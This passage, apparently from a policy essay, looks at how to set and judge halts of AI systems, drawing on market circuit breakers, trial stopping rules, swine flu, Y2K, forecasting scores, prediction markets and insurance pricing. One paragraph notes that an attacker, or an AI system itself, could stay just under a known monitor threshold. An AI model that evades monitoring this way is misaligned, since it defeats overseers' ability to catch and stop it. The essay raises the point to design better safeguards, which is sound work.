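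A published trigger is risky because people change their behaviour as it approaches. Traders who expect the market to close may rush to sell beforehand, which pushes prices down faster and brings on the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when it reached the second limit about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. But prices might have fallen quickly without the limits, as they had several times the previous summer.

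Studies that try to separate the two explanations have mixed results. In a 2003 study of price limits on individual shares in Taiwan, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found strong enough evidence to conclude that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms that examined the March 2020 halts found no significant magnet effect and recommended keeping the limits. The wide gap between 7% and 13% may have helped, since it gave traders less reason to fear that the first halt would lead straight to the second.

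Clinical trials use fixed triggers differently. A trial may run for years, and an independent committee checks the results several times along the way to see whether it should stop. Each look increases the risk of seeing a convincing result by chance. If a treatment does nothing, and researchers test for an effect five times at the usual 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding one. They can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table gives two standard sets of limits that keep the overall chance of a false result at 5% across five looks. Each limit is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment has no effect. For the trial to stop, the result's p-value must be below the limit for that look.

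| Look | Pocock limits | O'Brien-Fleming limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien-Fleming limits make it nearly impossible to stop a trial at the first interim check, when there is little data, and leave the final test almost as easy to pass as it would be without interim checks. This suits a trial looking for a benefit, since stopping too soon could put a useless drug on the market. It works less well for detecting harm, because patients may be getting hurt while the trial continues.

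The Women's Health Initiative, a large US study of hormone therapy, required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Its trial of oestrogen plus progestin enrolled 16,608 women and was due to run for about eight and a half years. The researchers stopped the treatment in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the evidence of increased breast cancer risk had crossed the limit for harm and a combined measure of the main risks and benefits also pointed towards harm. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were eight more invasive breast cancers, eight more strokes and seven more heart attacks or similar events, but also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

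Monitoring committees usually treat such limits as strong advice that they can overrule. A committee can notice that a result comes from a faulty laboratory or that another trial has just reported the same harm. But it must explain any departure from a rule it accepted before seeing the data. Staff at Davis-Besse had no such rule, only a deadline of 31 December that they had chosen because it was practical. Nobody had a good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be more dangerous in early January.

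### What carries over to AI

A fixed trigger works best for a short halt that people can easily reverse. A market that closes needlessly for 15 minutes loses little, so nobody has to examine the cause first. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is similar. The longer and more expensive the halt, the stronger the case for letting a committee decide and requiring it to justify any decision to ignore a written limit.

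Developers and regulators could also copy the idea of a separate, lower threshold for harm, so that pausing a model takes less evidence than declaring it safe. A company that tests a new model every week will eventually get a frightening result by chance, as a trial will. The sequential test described earlier is one way to allow for this.

The wording of the question put to staff deserves as much care as the break-even figure. Staff who are asked "Do you think this model will cause a disaster before the next review?" will almost always answer no, as the NRC's staff did. A better approach is to ask each of them for a probability and compare it with the break-even figure. They should also record which kinds of failure their estimate leaves out and what they are relying on people to do if something goes wrong. If the safety of an AI agent depends on an engineer noticing an alert and reacting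 within minutes, the company can test how often engineers manage it. The FAA's figure of 1 pilot in 100 was an assumption that simulator tests could have checked before the second crash.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Each of the other industries had a record of similar cases, though none had perfect data. The CDC could compare 6.8 million doses of one vaccine with the normal rate of a known illness. The FAA had decades of accident statistics, and the NRC could compare Davis-Besse with six almost identical reactors. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new one may behave differently from the last. The comparison that worked best at Davis-Besse may still be useful, because models that share training data and techniques probably share some of their faults. If testers found the same dangerous behaviour in six related models, a developer would need a good reason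 to believe that the seventh was free of it. A clean record in six related models would be less reassuring, since the seventh might be the first capable enough to do harm.

Another difference is what people use during the halt. When airlines parked the 737 MAX, most passengers flew on other aircraft that met the same safety standards, and people who missed a Johnson & Johnson dose could get a vaccine without the clotting risk. Users of a halted AI model may instead switch to a riskier one. Halting every model with the same fault would solve this only within one country. In March 2019, each country could close its own airspace to the 737 MAX, and the fleet was soon grounded worldwide. A country can't block a foreign AI model as easily, because people can reach it over the internet.

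Stopping also has to work, and in the other industries it mostly did. Airlines knew where all 387 MAX aircraft were, and clinics could stop giving the vaccine. The FAA changed its mind only in March 2019, after two crashes, and could still ground every aircraft. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the last good opportunity for that kind of halt is before publication, when there is the least evidence about the harm it might do.

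Traders change their behavior in response to a trigger, unlike reactor corrosion or blood clots, and people who misuse AI, or an AI system itself, might do the same. If a monitor halts any agent that makes 100 suspicious requests in an hour, an attacker who knows the limit can make 90. Keeping the exact number secret makes that harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company stopped when it had promised to. The company could publish the rule and give the number only to an independent auditor, who could check the company's records after each alert.

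## How can a halt be judged when the harm never came?

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rule for halting an AI system, but finding out whether the halt prevented any harm is much harder. If no attack follows, the halt may have stopped one, or there may never have been an attacker. Supporters can therefore call the halt a success and critics can call it a false alarm, based on the same evidence.

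An investigation can sometimes show that the danger was real. For example, engineers might search a halted model's logs and find an intruder with stolen passwords and a list of targets. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that there was no danger, particularly if the harm depended on what strangers would have done next. The June halt of Fable 5 was a case like this. It covered every user in the world, so there was no comparison group that kept the model. The model came back with a new classifier, so its later record doesn't show what the original version would have led to.

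### Judging a decision by its result

Decision theorists judge a bet by its stakes and odds, not by whether it won. Most people find this hard, even when they agree with it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of decisions, including all the relevant information the decision-maker had, then told them how each decision turned out.

One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

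| Experiment | Participants and task | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 to 3 | Ratings 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 students rated decisions about surgery and cancer tests from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| 3 | 40 students rated choices between sums of money and gambles, also from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher if a chosen gamble paid off, and 5.0 points higher if a rejected one would have lost |
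| 4 | 29 students rated physicians' decisions from −30 to 30 and their competence from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for decisions, 3.4 for competence |
| 5 | 111 students said whether they would let another student gamble for them | More willing after a win, less willing after a loss |

In the fifth experiment, students imagined a partner who drew from a deck with an unknown mix of cards, lost, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was sensible, because the losing card was evidence against the first deck. The partner lost again. Of the 29 students in this group, 12 became less willing to let the partner choose and 3 became more willing. When the partner won from the unknown deck and then switched, which made less sense, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

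After the first experiment, seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read about either a success or a failure, so nobody could compare the two. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, ratings of all decision-makers averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings more than failure lowers them.

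This bias probably works against people who order halts, because everyone can see the lost service but not an attack that didn't happen. It also makes people who take a risk look better than they should when no harm follows. If no breach had followed OpenAI's decision to carry on testing on 27 June, few people would have criticised the decision, though it would have been just as good or bad.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. The public is usually in that position after a government halts an AI system, which is a good reason to publish the evidence behind the decision.

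### The pandemic that didn't arrive

In January 1976 a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit died, about a dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. Nobody found it spreading anywhere else. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country before the next winter. Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and death. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the virus never caused a pandemic.

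Sencer and Millar, two leaders of the programme, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the direct cost of $137 million was small compared with the cost of a pandemic. But they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix alone was open to serious question.

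The incoming health secretary had asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, what could be learned from the swine flu programme. They reported in *The Swine Flu Affair* that most experts at the decisive meeting privately put the chance of a pandemic between about 2% and 20%, but never told each other their numbers. A $137 million programme breaks even at 20% if it would prevent $685 million of harm in a pandemic, and at 2% if it would prevent $6.85 billion. A repeat of 1918 would have justified the programme at either probability, while a mild pandemic might have justified it only at 20%.

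The side effect was later estimated to have killed about one in every two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 people in all. Nobody knew this in March, so it would be unfair to count it in full against the original decision, but officials can still be asked whether they allowed for unknown side effects when they planned to inject some 200 million people. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, worried about this and asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

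Officials had a serious argument against stockpiling the vaccine. It took two weeks to work, while the virus could make people ill within days and travel across the country by air. Sceptics in the states later claimed that they could have planned the programme and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. It is hard to know who was right, but the government didn't need to decide in March. Manufacturers had to order eggs quickly to make the vaccine, and Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for using that deadline to settle the separate question of whether to inject everyone. If a pandemic had come, people would have praised the officials, but the criticism would still hold because the officials had committed themselves months earlier than necessary.

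### The computers that kept working

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. The United States spent about $100 billion finding and fixing the problem. Hundreds of minor faults occurred when the date arrived, but none caused serious disruption. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* recounts that advocates took this outcome as evidence that the spending had worked, while sceptics took it as evidence of waste.

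*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the effort to prepare was justified. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money had been wasted. Both had taken sides beforehand. The committee had pressed for preparation, and Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued against most of it.

Unlike the swine flu programme, Y2K repairs can be judged by comparison, because some places did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses did nothing. Quiggin pointed out that they also had few problems. He also cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999.

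The committee admitted it was surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It suggested that countries that started late had learned from early starters, done more repairs in the last two months than anyone realised, and in many cases turned their clocks back. Faults also went unreported. Official sources in 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had found many. These explanations are plausible for Italy's banks, but less so for millions of small firms that made no preparations.

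The comparison suggests that checking every device was a poor use of money. It doesn't show that banks and power companies could safely have ignored their most important systems, because even Italy repaired some of those. Quiggin would have fixed a few systems in advance because they had to run without interruption, and fixed the rest only if they failed.

Better evidence also arrived before 1 January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. An organisation that had agreed in advance to cut its spending if the tests went well could have saved some money, though it would already have spent much of its budget.

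A proper study soon afterwards might have settled more of the argument. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that there had been almost no serious research on the question and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### How many quiet outcomes would it take?

Suppose an agency halts ten AI systems, each with a true and independent 10% risk of causing harm. The chance that none of the halts averted any harm is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even if the agency judged every case perfectly.

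A critic who believes the true risk was only 1% each time would expect all ten halts to be empty about 90% of the time. That result favours the critic over the agency by about 2.6 to 1. A reviewer who had thought the two equally credible would now give the agency's figure a 28% chance of being right. After a single empty halt, the reviewer would move only from 50% to 48%.

A 10% estimate of the chance that a threat is real would look implausible by the usual 5% standard only after 29 halts in a row with no real threat. For an estimate of 3.1%, the break-even probability for the compromised model discussed earlier, the number is about 95. Even this test assumes that investigators can find out afterwards which threats were real.

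### Scoring the people who make the estimates

A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, things given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Calibration doesn't measure how well someone can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

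Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose two analysts assess the same ten alerts, two of which turn out to be real. The first gives every alert a 20% chance. The second gives 70% to three alerts, including both real ones, and 5% to the other seven. Both are reasonably well calibrated, but the first analyst's Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.07 (lower is better). The second analyst's forecasts are far more useful to someone deciding which systems to halt.

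The score is much less informative about rare disasters. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, an analyst who forecasts that chance has an expected score of 0.000999, and one who calls disaster impossible has an expected score of 0.001. Over 1,000 forecasts, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the second analyst has a perfect record. A logarithmic score would give that analyst an infinite penalty, but only after a disaster happened.

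Halts make this worse by removing the outcomes that forecasters need to check their estimates. If a company halts every system it considers more than 3.1% likely to cause harm, only the estimates at or below that level are easy to check. Its highest estimates, which led to the most expensive decisions, are the hardest to check.

Companies can partly solve this problem by asking analysts to predict more frequent events, such as whether a second team will reproduce a jailbreak within a week or whether an investigation will find an intruder. An analyst could build a useful record on such questions within a year. Skill at answering them may not carry over to catastrophes, but an analyst who is regularly wrong about intruders probably shouldn't be trusted to predict catastrophes.

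### What to write down on the day

A reviewer can judge a single halt fairly if the people who ordered it wrote down their reasons at the time. For the compromised model, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 4% on average, with each person's own estimate |
| Loss from an attack | $20 billion |
| Chosen action | Halt for ten days, at a cost of $500 million, to avert 80% of the loss |
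| Alternative | Disable one capability, at a cost of $100 million, to avert 50% |
| What the estimates leave out | Harm from users who switch to a riskier model |
| What would change the decision | Restart early if engineers rule out an intruder |

The reviewer can find a mistake here without knowing whether there was an attacker. At a 4% chance of an attack, disabling one capability costs less on average than a full halt, so the company should have taken the narrower step. This is still true if investigators later find an attacker, even though the full halt would then, by luck, have saved $5.6 billion more than the narrower step.

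People can't reliably supply these figures later. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome would have seemed to others beforehand. An auditor should therefore keep a dated copy of the record.

Experts may refuse to give a number. The doctors in 1976 thought it unprofessional to put figures on judgements they couldn't test in a laboratory, though some later gave estimates anonymously for an academic study. Anonymous estimates are a sensible compromise. If even those aren't available, Neustadt and Fineberg recommended asking experts Alexander's question, which is what evidence would change their advice and what they would then advise.

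### Betting on the harm

A prediction market makes people back their estimates with money, whereas someone who only writes an estimate down loses little if it is wrong. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 4 cents suggests a probability of about 4%. Traders with better estimates can profit by correcting the price.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using prediction markets to make decisions. Traders would bet on how much harm will occur if officials halt a system, and separately on how much will occur if they don't. Officials could compare the prices of the two sets of bets and choose the safer option. Once they decide, the market would cancel and refund the bets on the option they rejected.

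Officials tend to halt systems that are already dangerous. Suppose 10% of systems are dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it keeps running and a 10% chance if officials halt it. Harmless systems never cause one. Officials halt 90% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the harmless ones. If traders know all this, market prices will imply a 6.7% chance of disaster after a halt and a 0.6% chance without one. Halting appears to make disaster more than ten times as likely, although it cuts the risk from a dangerous system by four-fifths.

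The prices are accurate, but they reflect what a halt would reveal about the system as well as what it would do, so they don't measure the effect of the halt alone. The problem shrinks if traders know everything that the officials know. Officials could also make a few decisions by lottery and let the contracts pay out only in those cases, since a random halt reveals nothing about the danger. That might be acceptable for a one-hour pause, but nobody should leave a dangerous system running because of a lottery.

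Another weakness of markets on catastrophes is that the winners may never get paid, and nobody could collect after human extinction. If traders believe that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening but that half of such disasters would also ruin the exchange, they will pay only about 5 cents for a contract worth $1 if the disaster happens.

Market prices can also make small risks look too large. Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 0.1%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 0.1 cents. Someone who bets against the disaster ties up 99.9 cents to earn a tenth of a cent, when a bank would pay 4% interest. Unless the exchange pays interest on deposits, few people will make that bet until the contract's price approaches 4 cents. An official who read that price as a 4% chance of disaster would halt the compromised model, whose threshold is 3.1%, even though the true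 risk was about a thirtieth of that threshold.

### What an insurance price reveals

Insurers have more practice at pricing rare losses, and they normally hold reserves to pay for them. Their prices can therefore serve as risk estimates, whether or not they also give a developer an incentive to be careful.

Investors in a catastrophe bond, for example, receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If they would lose everything and receive an extra 6% a year, they presumably think the annual chance of the disaster is below 6%. They want to be paid for taking the risk, so the extra interest is higher than the average loss. If they demand three times the average loss, the implied chance is 2%. A threshold of 3.1% lies between 2% and 6%, so an official would need to know how much of the extra interest was profit to tell whether the chance exceeded the threshold.

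An insurer also prices only the losses its contract covers. The price of a policy that pays up to $100 million gives almost no information about how likely a $20 billion attack is compared with a $200 million one, because the insurer pays the same for both.

A refusal to insure is even harder to interpret. In April 1976 the vaccine manufacturer Merck told the government that its insurer would cover only negligence or other fault by the company. Because so many people would be vaccinated, the insurer thought it impractical to find broader cover at virtually any price. The insurer was worried about the number of possible claims and had not predicted Guillain-Barré syndrome, so treating its refusal as a medical warning because of what happened in December would be another case of outcome bias. Sencer and Millar thought the public did take the manufacturers' demand for government protection as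 a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

### Paying to press the switch

MakerDAO, an online organisation that issued a digital currency called Dai, built a bet into its emergency shutdown, which would freeze the system and let people exchange their Dai for a share of the assets behind it. Holders of MKR, the organisation's voting token, could force a shutdown without a vote by jointly giving up enough tokens, originally 50,000. They could not take the tokens back.

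At $500 a token, triggering the switch would cost $25 million. If an attack would cost holders $200 million and a shutdown would prevent all of it, shutting down is worthwhile for them as a group when the chance of an attack is above 12.5%. But a few people have to give up the tokens while everyone benefits. If those few would bear only $50 million of the loss, they will wait until the chance is above 50%. This cost discourages frivolous halts but can also discourage necessary ones. Nor does it stop everyone with a bad motive, since someone who had bet heavily on a fall in MKR's price might gain more from a shutdown than the tokens cost.

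In March 2020 the price of ether, the main asset behind Dai, fell by almost half in a day. Auctions malfunctioned, some bidders got ether for nothing, and the system was left several million dollars short. Members discussed an emergency shutdown but decided to sell new MKR tokens to cover the gap. MakerDAO shut down an older version of Dai that May, but this was a planned retirement. Nobody appears to have given up tokens to trigger a shutdown in an emergency. The organisation renamed itself Sky in 2024 and moved its voting to a new token in 2025, and the old mechanism seems to be out of use.

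An AI company shouldn't charge its engineers for raising an alarm, but a regulator might ask for a deposit when a company wants a rival's model halted. The regulator would do better to keep the deposit only if the company had invented or withheld evidence, which investigators can check even if the harm never comes. If it kept the deposit whenever investigators found no threat, companies would soon stop making requests, because 24 out of 25 requests justified by a 4% chance of an attack would lose their deposits.
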